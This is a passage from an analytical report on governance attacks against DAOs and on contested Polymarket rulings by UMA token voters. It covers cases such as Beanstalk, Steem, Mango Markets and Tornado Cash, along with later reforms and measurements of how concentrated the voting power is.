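5. The attacker called Beanstalk's emergency function, which carries out a proposal with that much support without waiting for the vote to end.
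6. The code released the assets, and the attacker repaid the loan.

Everything after the first step happened in a single transaction, so no other voter could respond. At a two-thirds threshold, an attacker needs two new votes for every honest one. If voting weight roughly followed the value of deposits, $1 billion could have outvoted $500 million of honest deposits. Beanstalk lost about $182 million in total, which suggests that it held much less than $500 million. The attacker made a profit of around $76 million, and much of the rest of the loss was presumably value that disappeared when confidence in Beanstalk's own token collapsed.

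In February 2020, researchers had already warned MakerDAO, which runs another stablecoin, that a flash loan could capture its vote and put about half a billion dollars at risk. That October, a project called BProtocol used a flash loan to vote in MakerDAO, though only to speed up its own proposal. MakerDAO then added safeguards. Beanstalk launched with the same weakness, which its emergency function made worse.

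Ordinary loans, which last longer, have also caused alarm. In January 2022 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, allegedly borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's token to influence a poll. He returned the tokens without voting after others noticed. A similar attempt on Compound, which critics also attributed to Sun, failed within weeks. Both loans were visible on the blockchain, and the voting schedule gave people time to find them.

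### Votes held for customers

Sun had already been involved in a much larger fight over Steem, a social media blockchain run by 20 "witnesses" whom token holders elect. In February 2020 he bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website, along with about 65 million STEEM tokens. Estimates of his share range from 20 percent of the vote to 30 percent of the token supply. The witnesses feared a takeover, and on 24 February they changed the software so that those tokens could not be used to vote.

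On 2 March, the exchanges Huobi, Binance and Poloniex locked up more than 42 million STEEM and voted with it, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Much of it belonged to their customers. The votes helped Sun's side install 20 witnesses of its own and undo the freeze. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing the whole committee of witnesses took less than an hour.

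Both sides claimed to be defending the rules. The original witnesses had disabled tokens that Sun had paid for, and the crypto news site ForkLog reported that Sun said the aim was to protect "the sanctity of private property" from "malicious hackers". His complaint has some merit, but it doesn't justify exchanges voting with their customers' money. Huobi and Binance denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes the next day, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020).

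Sun kept control of Steem, but much of the community left. On 17 March leading developers announced Hive, a copy of the blockchain that gave new tokens to STEEM holders but excluded Sun's 65 million STEEM. Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover*, which is openly hostile to Sun, notes that Binance and Huobi also supported the new chain. The fork let the losing side rebuild what it valued because a social network consists mostly of its users and their posts, but a fork would not have recovered money taken from a treasury.

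An exchange that votes with deposited tokens pays nothing for them, and if the vote ruins their price, its customers bear the loss. The customers may not know that a vote is taking place. An exchange can also gain this voting power without intending to. In October 2022, Binance delegated its customers' Uniswap tokens to itself and later said this was an accident.

### Votes taken in the attack itself

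In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, the token that governed the lending platform Mango Markets. The platform's software used the inflated price, so he could borrow against it until he had nearly emptied the treasury. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the amount at $116 million.

He then offered the DAO a settlement in which he would return most of the money if it used its treasury to repay the platform's bad debt. The proposal would also have barred token holders from taking legal action against him. It failed, but the DAO passed another version, and he returned part of the money.

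Eisenberg took the money through price manipulation, not a vote, but the attack also left him with voting tokens that he could use to approve his own settlement. The law firm McMillan asks how such a vote can be fair or binding when the exploiter can take part "with the proceeds of the attack" while the victims lose their individual right to decide. It also questions whether token holders can validly promise not to file criminal complaints.

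The settlement did not protect Eisenberg from prosecution. A jury convicted him in April 2024, and a federal judge threw out the verdict in May 2025. Neither decision depended on who had won the DAO's vote. Of these cases, Mango comes closest to a vote that settles a dispute, and the person with the most to gain could vote with disputed assets.

### Votes for rent

LobbyFi lets token holders sell their votes openly while keeping their tokens. They delegate their voting power to LobbyFi and can withdraw the delegation at any time. For each proposal, LobbyFi offers the combined votes as a single block, either at a fixed price or in an auction. In an auction, buyers bid for "For" or "Against", and the side with the higher total wins the block if that total reaches a minimum price. If neither side reaches it, LobbyFi abstains with the whole block. Abstentions still count towards the quorum, so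 unsold votes can help a proposal pass.

LobbyFi's largest reported success has been in Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a network built on Ethereum. DefiLlama found that holders had delegated 18.9 million ARB tokens to LobbyFi. In early 2024, less than 1 percent of the 10 billion ARB tokens were used in an average vote. LobbyFi's block would be roughly a quarter of that turnout, though a contested vote could attract many more tokens.

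When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges about 1 percent of the expected gain. A company seeking a $1 million grant would pay around $10,000 for the block of votes. For other proposals, the team tries to charge less than it would cost to get votes in other ways, such as borrowing tokens.

LobbyFi relies on its staff's judgement to prevent theft. They can refuse to sell votes on a proposal they consider harmful, and the block then votes against it. This may well stop an attempt to empty the treasury. It is less likely to stop an overly generous grant, because the 1 percent price is meant for proposals with an obvious beneficiary. Arbitrum's experience is evidence that a market for votes exists and that large holders will supply it, but not that anyone has used LobbyFi to rob a DAO.

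An earlier attempt to buy votes was much cruder. In September 2021, a proposal to Venus, a lending platform, would have handed control of its voting and finances to a new group called Team Bravo. Its author promised supporters about $29 million in tokens. The proposal passed, but Venus's developers cancelled it.

### The vote that approved the wrong code

The attack on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of crypto payments, shows that an attacker can capture a DAO without outvoting its members. In May 2023 the attacker bought some of its TORN tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the DAO had already accepted. Members approved it without noticing an extra function that let the attacker destroy the approved program and put a different one in its place.

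Replacing the approved code gave the attacker about 1.2 million governance tokens and control of the DAO, which the community later regained. Unlike the Build Finance attacker, this one did not need enough tokens to win the vote, because honest voters supplied the majority for what they thought was a routine change. A higher threshold would therefore not have helped. The software should have checked that the code it was about to run was the code members had approved.

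Deception and bought votes also work well together. Beanstalk's attacker used a charitable description as cover, and Synthetify's hid the theft among meaningless proposals.

### Conditions that made the attacks possible

Low turnout is the most common weakness. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured in early 2024, voters used an average of 5 percent of all tokens, so an attacker with a few percent can often win. In 2021 an attacker took over Yuan Finance with 4 percent of its tokens.

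Whether members are paying attention may matter more than how many usually vote. Build Finance's members defeated the first proposal when they knew about it, then lost to a nearly identical one a day or so later. Fabi and colleagues found that successful attacks mostly happened where inactive users let attackers experiment without scrutiny. But at Compound, the votes against the proposal alone came to about 6 percent of all COMP, compared with a normal total of about 5 percent. The opponents lost because the running tally didn't show the votes the group was holding back.

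Quorums don't help much against a well-funded attacker. Han, Lee and Li (2025) explain in *A Review of DAO Governance* that DAOs tend to set quorums low or do without them because so few people vote. Compound required 400,000 votes, and the Golden Boys had enough to meet that quorum by themselves. A quorum only stops attackers who own fewer tokens than it requires, and if it is too high, the DAO can't get ordinary business done.

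When voting power changes hands easily, people can attack a DAO without any lasting interest in it. Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), tracked governance tokens and found that people often use them for one action and then sell them. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, proposed taking over its assets, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens, all within ten hours, and so was only briefly exposed to a fall in their price.

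Instant execution removes the last chance to respond to an attack, and it was decisive at Beanstalk. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, nine of the 24 DAOs that vote directly on the blockchain carry out decisions with no delay. Compound's two-day timelock didn't reverse the result, but it left time to negotiate. An opponent also used that time to file a rival proposal, for which the software would record voting weights before the group could use the extra 499,000 tokens.

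A large treasury gives attackers a motive, especially if it holds assets other than the DAO's own token, which is likely to fall in price after an attack. In early 2024, Ampleforth's holdings of such assets were worth about five times as much as all its delegated votes. Attackers can also take more than the treasury holds. At Build Finance, much of the money came from exchange pools, which the attacker could drain because winning the vote gave them the right to mint tokens. Fabi and colleagues describe this as a pattern in which attackers first pass a proposal that changes who controls the system or how it approves decisions, then take the money.

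*Blockchain Governance* (2024) estimates that changing the result of most votes in four of the largest DAOs by buying tokens would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This estimate assumes the attacker pays the market price and everyone else votes as before. But Beanstalk's attacker did not have to buy the tokens, and Compound's group succeeded with far less money by surprising its opponents.

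### Defences that worked

The most reliable defence so far has been a trusted party who can veto a proposal or refuse to carry it out. Pahari and colleagues identified ten attacks in which somebody acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party had this power. In July 2022 the team behind Yam Finance cancelled a disguised proposal that would have given an attacker control of a $3.1 million treasury. Someone at Yuan Finance had a veto but did not use it in time to prevent a takeover, though later vetoes protected the treasury. Compound added a vetoer after its settlement with Humpy.

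Rules against late voting would probably have protected Compound more easily. Angle, Origin and Frax extend a vote by two days if it reaches its quorum late, and Lido allows only votes against a proposal on the last day. Of the 48 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample, only these four had such protection. Seven others, including Uniswap, had all three of Compound's weaknesses: voting power that anyone could buy, no protection against late votes and nobody to block a bad proposal.

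ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, added defenses before anyone attacked it. After a security review in March 2024, it delegated 4 million tokens to a program that can only vote against proposals, and in July it created a council that can veto them. Meanwhile, someone had bought ENS tokens almost every day for 382 days and accumulated 1.5 million. Their intent is unknown. alextnetto.eth and colleagues, whose firm did the review, believe this buyer can no longer capture the DAO.

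Indexed Finance survived without a veto, partly by luck. Its first attacker bought slightly too few tokens. A second attacker, six days later, had enough to win, but members had already proposed permanently locking the remaining assets. That proposal would take effect first, and the attacker had bought in too late to vote it down. Since nobody wanted to lose the assets, the attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw.

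In December 2023, the arbitration service Kleros used its own court to protect a treasury. Its DAO votes off the blockchain, and anyone can then submit a list of decisions to carry out. An attacker, probably using a custom program that avoided the usual alerts, submitted a false list that would have paid out 46 ether. Somebody noticed and submitted a competing list, which Kleros's jurors chose. The jurors only had to determine which list matched the DAO's decisions. The court worked because somebody spotted the false list in time to challenge it.

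### Limits of the evidence

We can't infer from these cases how often attacks succeed. Feichtinger and colleagues found their 28 incidents by searching the web and asking experts, which favours cases that somebody noticed and wrote about. An abandoned attempt may leave no trace except a few token purchases. A large holder who quietly wins an overpriced contract may never appear in a list of attacks.

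The counts also depend on what people consider a success. Fabi and colleagues list 15 incidents and classify ten as successful, including the $10,000 payment at Indexed Finance and a coding error at Compound in 2021 that released about $147 million in tokens. Fabi and colleagues classify Tornado Cash as a failure because the community regained control. They also classify Compound's Proposal 289 as a failure because no money moved, even though Humpy obtained concessions. Their latest case is from July 2024. DAOs may have become safer since then, or attackers may have turned to methods that are harder to recognise.

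A vote over a treasury also differs from a ruling on facts. Investing in goldCOMP may have been a terrible idea, but a vote for it was not a false statement. Under Compound's rules, the vote depended only on what token holders wanted, which makes Humpy's defence hard to dismiss. An oracle is supposed to report what happened, so holders who knowingly vote for a false answer can't defend themselves by pointing out that they had the most tokens.

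A DAO attacker can take money directly from the treasury, while someone who corrupts an oracle usually needs a bet or contract that pays out on the false answer. Most of these DAOs also had no slashing to discourage voters from joining the wrong side. The attacks are therefore better evidence of how someone could obtain votes in an oracle than of the sums involved or the likelihood of success.

In some DAOs, the outcome of a governance vote can depend on a dispute vote. CoW Protocol and SuperRare vote off the blockchain and use an UMA system called oSnap to carry out the results. If someone challenges the claim that a proposal passed, UMA's token holders decide whether it did. Anyone who controlled that vote could move money from a DAO whose members had voted no.

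## Contested rulings by token-voting oracles

Traders have repeatedly accused large UMA holders of deciding Polymarket disputes in their own favour. Proving this requires showing that the ruling was bad, that the voters who swung it stood to gain, and that the market's rules didn't support the same outcome.

### The Ukraine minerals deal

The most serious accusation concerns a Polymarket question from March 2025, "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" President Trump's government was negotiating with Ukraine for American access to its minerals. The market's implied chance of "Yes" rose from 9 percent on 24 March to 100 percent by the next day, and the market resolved to "Yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed to anything.

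Somebody proposed "Yes" with about a week of March left, and others challenged it. Neither "Yes" nor "No" was right yet, since the governments might still have reached a deal by the deadline. UMA's voters can answer "too early" in such cases, which keeps a market open. They chose "Yes" even though Polymarket had issued a clarification that this was premature because there was no mutual agreement, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

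Polymarket users blamed a large holder of UMA tokens for the ruling. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025) reports X user @Web3Marmot's claim that one person had voted from three accounts with 5 million UMA tokens, or 25 percent of the votes. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) instead accuses the owner of the wallet BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and was one of UMA's five largest stakers. The Block did not confirm that the three accounts belonged to one person, and neither article says whether BornTooLate.eth was one of them.

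Even 5 million tokens could not have decided the vote alone. If they made up a quarter of the votes, voters used about 20 million tokens, and "Yes" needed at least 13 million to reach UMA's 65 percent threshold. So other holders must have supplied at least 8 million, over half of the remaining votes. They may have colluded with the whale or agreed with the answer. *SoK* gives this case as an example of a third possibility, that holders were afraid to vote against a whale, but UMA's slashing is so light that this fear would be out of proportion to the penalty.

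Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but refused to refund anyone because this "wasn't a market failure". A team member called the situation unprecedented and said that staff had spent all day in "war rooms" with UMA to stop it happening again. These statements are hard to reconcile, since traders could reasonably call it a failure if voters ignored the platform's own reading of its rules and paid the wrong side. Polymarket had also overruled UMA before, in 2024, when UMA's voters decided that Barron Trump had not been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT.

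People whom CoinDesk calls "UMA supporters" denied that this was an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. They were right in a narrow sense, because the software counted the votes correctly and the winning answer had enough of them. CoinDesk seems to have reconsidered its own description. Its first headline referred to a "UMA Governance Attack" by a "Rogue Actor", and the next day it changed the headline to one about a clash between communities, though the text still described an attack.

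The known profits were small. CoinDesk found that the most successful trader in the market made just over $55,000 and the least successful lost about $73,000. A trader could have made $55,000 by buying about 60,000 "Yes" shares at 9 cents each, for a total of about $5,400. CoinDesk estimated that BornTooLate.eth's tokens had cost more than $2 million. The owner had started collecting them over a year earlier, so probably didn't buy them for this market.

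Small profits make it unlikely that anyone bought $2 million of tokens just to win this bet, but they are weaker evidence against manipulation by someone who already held the tokens. Such a holder would still profit from a $55,000 gain if the tokens lost less than about 2.7 percent of their value. The largest winner's profit also covers only one account, and a careful attacker could have used several. The $7 million reported in the press is the market's trading volume, which doesn't show how much the winners made, since they could not win more than the losers had put in.

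So the ruling was almost certainly wrong, and at least one very large holder voted for it. Capture is a plausible explanation, but the news reports don't show that the holder had a bet. @Web3Marmot alleged that influential users "secure positions and then vote in their favor", but neither The Block nor CoinDesk matched a voter to a winning trading account. A voter could have held shares under another name or made a private bet. A voter could also have read "agrees" loosely and thought that reports of a deal in the works were enough, although Polymarket's clarification had ruled out that reading.

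### Zelensky's suit

A few months later, Polymarket traders argued over what counts as a suit, in a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear one before July. He usually wore military clothing, but on 24 June he wore a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers to a NATO summit in The Hague. The first proposed answer was "Yes", but after nine days and several disputes, the market resolved to "No".

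DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* sets out both sides. Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, argued that voters' own views about fashion were irrelevant, because under the rules the question was whether the media believed Zelensky's outfit was a suit. Most outlets that covered the summit said it was. Traders on the other side pointed out that the jacket was more stylised than a normal suit jacket and that Zelensky wore no tie. They also had a precedent, because UMA's voters had decided that a similar outfit he wore in May was not a suit.

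If Hamilton described the rule correctly, he had the better argument. But the precedent gave voters an ordinary reason to choose "No", since rejecting an outfit and then accepting nearly the same one a few weeks later would look arbitrary. Precedent also matters more in a vote like UMA's than for a single judge, because the last ruling on a similar question is an obvious Schelling point. Voters can therefore repeat a mistake without anyone trying to profit from it.

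The evidence that conflicts of interest influenced the vote consists mostly of accusations. Critics told DL News that little would stop large UMA holders from secretly working with bettors when a question was ambiguous. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, said he had seen no evidence of collusion and that token holders wanted to protect the value of their tokens. In another article, DL News reported that two people accused of using multiple Discord and Polymarket accounts to steer opinion denied it and accused other groups of coordinating. These accounts don't establish who voted "No" or why. Lambur's argument about the token's value is also weakest when a question is as ambiguous as this one.

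Reports of the market's size varied widely. DL News reported $14 million, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* later said that more than $160 million was "riding on" the decision. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the final volume at $242 million, with more than 57 percent of it from the last six days. People therefore traded about $138 million after the market should have closed, when they were mainly betting on what UMA's voters would do.

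Volume counts a share every time somebody sells it. If two traders sell the same thousand shares back and forth, volume rises with each sale, but a false ruling could still change the payout on only a thousand shares. The $242 million is therefore a poor measure of what a corrupt voter could have gained from the suit ruling. It does show that a dispute can attract money, which gives voters more chances to acquire a financial interest in the result before they vote.

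### Strategy's bitcoin and the Iran deal

In the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale, Polymarket's note ruling out late confirmation is a simpler explanation for the "No" outcome than capture by large holders. Critics say large holders lined up behind "No" once Polymarket gave its guidance, according to an article published by the crypto exchange MEXC.

Large token holders with "No" shares may have voted to protect their bets, but they would have cast the same vote if they were following the note. About 98.6 percent of the voting power was on "No", so holders of roughly a third of it would have had to abandon that answer before it fell below the threshold. Blaming interested voters for the result would require evidence that their bets changed votes on that scale. The critics' evidence is that voting power was concentrated, which makes this possible but doesn't show that it happened.

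A nearly identical market on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 30 June resolved to "Yes", according to another MEXC article. The two rulings are consistent if confirmation has to arrive before the deadline, because the 1 June filing that failed to prove a sale in the May market was too late for that market but in time for the June one. A stronger objection than inconsistency is that applying this rule to people who had already placed their bets may have been unfair.

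Two weeks after the Strategy vote, UMA's voters faced a larger market on whether the United States and Iran would make peace. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* on 15 June that the question was still disputed and that nine holders controlled half of the voting power.

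An interim agreement doesn't sound permanent, so there was a strong literal argument against "Yes". But governments often announce a permanent end to fighting and leave the details for later. The rule needed to say which kind of announcement would count. Under a 65 percent threshold, nine holders with half the votes could not have passed an answer alone, but they could have blocked one. Dina's figures show how few people would have had to agree, but not what those people had bet. The $345 million is again a poor guide to what they could have won.

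### The lawsuit over the Strategy ruling

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket on 3 July 2026 in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that they also named as defendants Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, its chief marketing officer, Matthew Modabber, and other people and companies connected with it.

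The traders say their "Yes" shares won and that Polymarket owes them $1 for each. They allege breach of contract, breach of the duty to deal in good faith, and deceptive practices and false advertising under New York law. If the contract claims fail, they argue that Polymarket was unjustly enriched. According to The Defiant, they also want restitution, triple damages and an injunction.

UMA's voters made the ruling, so the traders have to explain why Polymarket should pay for it. According to COIN360's summary, they argue that Polymarket controlled the rules by drafting the market's terms and issuing clarifications. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that the process for finding the truth is open to manipulation. The two arguments are independent, so if Polymarket's clarifying note decided the outcome, a court could find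 for the traders without deciding whether any large token holder had misbehaved.

Under Polymarket's documentation, a market's detailed rules, not its title, determine how it resolves. This helps Polymarket if those rules required confirmation by the deadline. But under the same documentation, a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". The traders can argue that the note changed that intent by turning a question about when Strategy sold bitcoin into one about when it filed a form.

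When the July coverage appeared, the complaint had just been filed, Polymarket had not responded publicly, and the court had not ruled. Burwick Law, which brought the case, said it was considering similar claims from other traders.

### Approved proposers

The first major change Polymarket and UMA made to their system after the Ukraine ruling was to restrict who could propose answers. Lee Poettcker wrote the plan in July 2025, and it passed UMA's governance vote on 6 August. The initial list of approved proposers had 37 addresses, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). They belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made over 20 proposals with an accuracy above 95 percent. UMA later relaxed the requirements and lengthened the list.

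The change was mainly meant to prevent careless and premature proposals, which could delay a market by up to four days, and it seems to have done so. Besides the fall in disputes, UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent in the first month. This compares only one month with another, so a different mix of markets may explain some of the drop, but a drop that large is probably real.

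The list of approved proposers does much less about capture, because the same people still vote. Poettcker (2025), in *UMIP-189*, promised easier administration for Polymarket "without diminishing the role of UMA governance", and anyone can still challenge a proposal. Under the new rule, an attacker in the Ukraine market who was not on the list would have needed a willing approved proposer to propose "Yes" in March. But after the deadline, an honest proposer would have answered "No", and the attacker could have forced a vote by challenging that answer twice, typically at a cost of $750 each time. An attacker with enough tokens to win the vote would have got that money back.

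The list therefore stops an outsider from forcing an early vote, but a large token holder can still contest the answer later. Critics quoted by The Block said that the list centralised the system and that clearer market rules would have reduced disputes more effectively. UMA replies that the list is meant to select accurate proposers, not to restrict proposals to "known or trusted actors". But Risk Labs can change the list at its own discretion, so proposers still have to trust Risk Labs.

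### Clarifications that voters follow

The more important change is in how voters treat Polymarket's clarifications. They voted against one in the Ukraine case. According to PolymarketGuide's *Market Clarifications*, part of an independent handbook, they have sometimes done the same in other markets, but the standard practice is now to follow the clarifications. Once Polymarket has given its view, voters usually disregard UMA's arguments.

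The clarifications are not officially binding. Polymarket's documentation says only that voters "should" consider them. The contracts that OpenZeppelin reviewed in July 2026 store each one in a permanent list for information, but do not force the vote to follow it. OpenZeppelin assumed in its review that UMA's voters would immediately take any updated rules into account, so the system depends on voters choosing to follow them.

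In spring 2026, Polymarket users bet on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March. When reporters asked Trump whether the two had spoken about the war with Iran, he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that on 29 March a voter with about 10 percent of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord, and the odds of "Yes" climbed to 96.5 percent without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that credible reports had not reached a consensus that the call took place. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to "No".

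Two of the voters in that market had bets on "No" and voted "No". This is direct evidence that voters had an interest in the result, which the Ukraine case lacks. But the clarification swayed dozens of people, so these two probably didn't decide the outcome. They may also have believed what they voted for, since people tend to bet on the answer they think is right, and an honest trader who later votes will usually vote the same way.

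Announcements like the 10 percent voter's create another risk. Polymarket lets people trade while UMA votes, so a large holder could buy "Yes" shares, announce a "Yes" vote and sell at the higher price before the ruling, profiting even if "Yes" lost. Hidden ballots can't prevent this, and neither can a clarification that arrives after the sale. Devor reports no evidence that the 10 percent voter did this.

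Clarifications create a similar opportunity for anyone who learns of one early. PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket Clarification* describes a disputed market in which the company announced that it might issue a clarification at 7 pm and then did so, an hour before voting began. The clarification allowed voters to use information published after the market's deadline. Polymarket decided the opposite in the Strategy case. The wording of the two markets may explain the difference, but traders could hardly have predicted it from the titles, and users complained at the time about inconsistency.

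UMA says it has since agreed on cut-off times with Polymarket so that voters have enough time to consider a clarification. This should help voters, but not people who placed their bets weeks earlier under a different understanding of the rules.

### From the voters to the operator

These changes have made it harder for a whale to repeat the Ukraine ruling. The whale would need to win over voters who are now used to following Polymarket, and the company can enter a result itself under the latest contracts. According to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket and UMA*, Polymarket used to step in after a bad ruling, sometimes by refunding the losers, and now prefers to influence the vote beforehand.

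But much of the protection comes from taking the decision away from the voters. Polymarket writes the question, interprets it during the dispute, and chooses who may propose an answer. If voters almost always follow its interpretation, the vote mainly confirms a decision the company has already made. Slashing then also favours Polymarket, because a voter who believes a clarification contradicts the original rules and votes against it will probably end up in the minority and pay a small penalty.

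Risk Labs and UMA's staff have gained power too. According to OpenZeppelin's review, UMA's team opens each request for an answer, and a trusted "resolver" must settle the request before the market receives a final result. The resolver is not supposed to choose the answer but can delay it, and the contracts set no limit on how long a market can stay unresolved. OpenZeppelin treats all these people as fully trusted, which is normal when defining the scope of an audit, but UMA's designers had hoped to do without trusted officials.

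Users may still be better off this way. A named operator can explain its decisions and change its policies, and it has a reputation to protect across thousands of markets, whereas a large token holder may care about only one. Wood and Bush also could not easily have sued anonymous token holders. But nobody independent checks the operator's clarifications, so if Polymarket misreads its own rules, voters who follow its clarifications will repeat the mistake.

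Conflicts of interest also remain a problem when Polymarket doesn't comment on a dispute. Devor examined 50 rulings from a recent four-month period, well after the list of approved proposers was introduced, and found voters with live bets in 36 of them. Lambur replied that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If so, voters with conflicts of interest are common but have mostly been harmless. The reforms don't prevent them from voting, though, and they would have more influence in a close vote on an ambiguous question.

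Polymarket has dropped the token vote for some questions. It settles markets on short-term price movements with an average price from Chainlink, a data provider, so there is nothing to propose or dispute. On its regulated American exchange, which opened at the end of 2025, its own staff decide whether a market has met its criteria, according to PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?*. Polymarket evidently thinks American customers and regulators don't need a token vote to trust the result.

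### Kleros and Augur

We can't tell from UMA's history whether anyone has captured a Kleros jury or an Augur dispute. The attacker who targeted Kleros's treasury in December 2023 lost in Kleros's court. That attacker tried to get the DAO to accept a false list, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a large holder tried to buy or bribe the jurors.

Even a spotless record would be hard to interpret, because an attack is worthwhile only if a ruling moves enough money. A Kleros juror pool could be easy to corrupt and still attract no attackers if most of its cases involved small sums. Random juror selection and the possibility of appeal would also deter an attacker who couldn't be sure of getting a majority on the panel. Outsiders couldn't tell which of these had kept the court safe without a case that involved a lot of money and a party willing to cheat.

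Quiet captures should be rarer on Augur for a different reason. A determined opponent can force a fork, which every token holder has to notice. That should deter someone hoping to steal a modest sum unobserved. But if the victims can't afford the next bond, a false answer could stand without a fork or much publicity. A lack of famous scandals would therefore be weak evidence that Augur's rulings were sound.

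## Measurements of who holds the votes

Well-known scandals are a poor guide to how easily someone could capture an ordinary vote, so researchers have measured how voting weight is distributed across whole populations of wallets, whether or not anyone has abused it.

### Three measures of concentration

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to almost 1, when one holder has everything. It equals the average difference between two randomly chosen holdings, divided by twice the average holding. The top-1% share is the fraction of all tokens held by the largest 1 percent of wallets. The smallest majority coalition is the smallest number of wallets that together hold more than half of the votes.

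These measures can disagree. Suppose 100 wallets share 1,000 tokens in one of two ways:

| | One wallet has 505 tokens, 99 have 5 each | Ten wallets have 91 tokens each, 90 have 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Top-1% share | 50.5% | 9.1% |
| Smallest majority coalition | 1 | 6 |

The system with ten large wallets is much less equal by the Gini coefficient. But six of those wallets would have to agree to win a vote, while in the other system the holder of 505 tokens can win every vote alone. A high Gini coefficient may only mean that a system has many tiny accounts. The size of the smallest coalition that can win a vote is the better guide to capture, if it is calculated with the system's own threshold, which is 65 percent for UMA.

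All three measures count wallets rather than people. One person can spread tokens over many wallets, which makes a system look more equal than it is. In the Ukraine dispute, critics accused one person of voting from three accounts. An exchange's wallet can make a system look less equal than it is, because it may hold the tokens of thousands of customers who have never discussed a vote.

### Proposers and challengers on Polymarket

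UMA's voters can decide a market only after somebody has proposed an answer and somebody has challenged it. Nechepurenko traced both steps for all 185,550 questions Polymarket had set up on the blockchain by the end of November 2025.

A few addresses make most of the proposals. On the version of Polymarket's contracts that supports the list of approved proposers, 89 addresses made 27,378 proposals in November 2025. The busiest made 45 percent of them, and the top five made 71 percent. In September the busiest had made 66 percent. The first answers proposed in November matched the final result 99.9 percent of the time, but that figure includes answers that nobody challenged, which automatically become the final result.

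Challenges came from a wider group than proposals did. In the same month and on the same contracts, 39 addresses made 64 challenges, and the busiest made only eight. The number of challengers matters more for safety than the number of proposers, because a dominant proposer can't get a false answer through if enough other people are checking. The figures suggest that a fair number of people are checking, although a false answer that everyone missed wouldn't show up in them.

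Very few proposals end in a decisive token vote. UMA's voters can settle a market only when a question is disputed again after an earlier challenge has reset it. In Nechepurenko's data, 253 of the 1,604 disputes were at this stage, or about one for every 630 proposals.

Question creators posted 1,549 clarifications, which affected 1,350 questions, or fewer than one in a hundred. Nechepurenko matched the clarifications to oracle requests, and in 227 of the 1,711 pairings the clarification came after a proposal. A clarification at that point can help one side of an ongoing disagreement. The timing alone doesn't show that it changed the result, and the creator may have stepped in because the dispute had exposed a gap in the rules.

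### UMA's largest voters

The most useful measurement of UMA's voting weight is in *SoK*, the 2025 survey of prediction markets. *SoK* used a public dashboard of blockchain data and found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes and the 13 largest controlled more than 65 percent. The 13 largest wallets therefore had enough votes to pass any answer, and the five largest had more than enough to block one.

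These percentages slightly overstate the wallets' power because they appear to be shares of the votes cast, whereas UMA's threshold applies to all staked tokens. If the holders of a tenth of the stake don't vote, 65 percent of the votes cast is 58.5 percent of the stake, and the 13 wallets would need a few other voters to reach the threshold. The five largest would hold about 41 percent of the stake, which is still enough to block an answer.

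Bloomberg's analysis in May 2026 covered a longer period of three years and found that nine wallets accounted for half of the voting power among the more than 6,400 addresses that had voted, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*. This roughly agrees with the dashboard, although a three-year total may include wallets that have since stopped voting. BitcoinWorld goes too far in concluding that the nine wallets have the final say on large bets, because they can't pass an answer alone.

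The Wall Street Journal looked at individual disputes in the same month. The Defiant reports that in most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. The Journal linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money bet on the answer. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) gives the same figures.

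Devor found voters with live bets in 36 out of 50 rulings, which is far more than one in five. The difference may reflect a real increase, since Devor studied a recent four-month period, or it may come from a different choice of disputes or a better way of tracing wallets. Both counts probably miss some conflicts, because a voter can bet from an account that nobody has connected to their UMA wallet.

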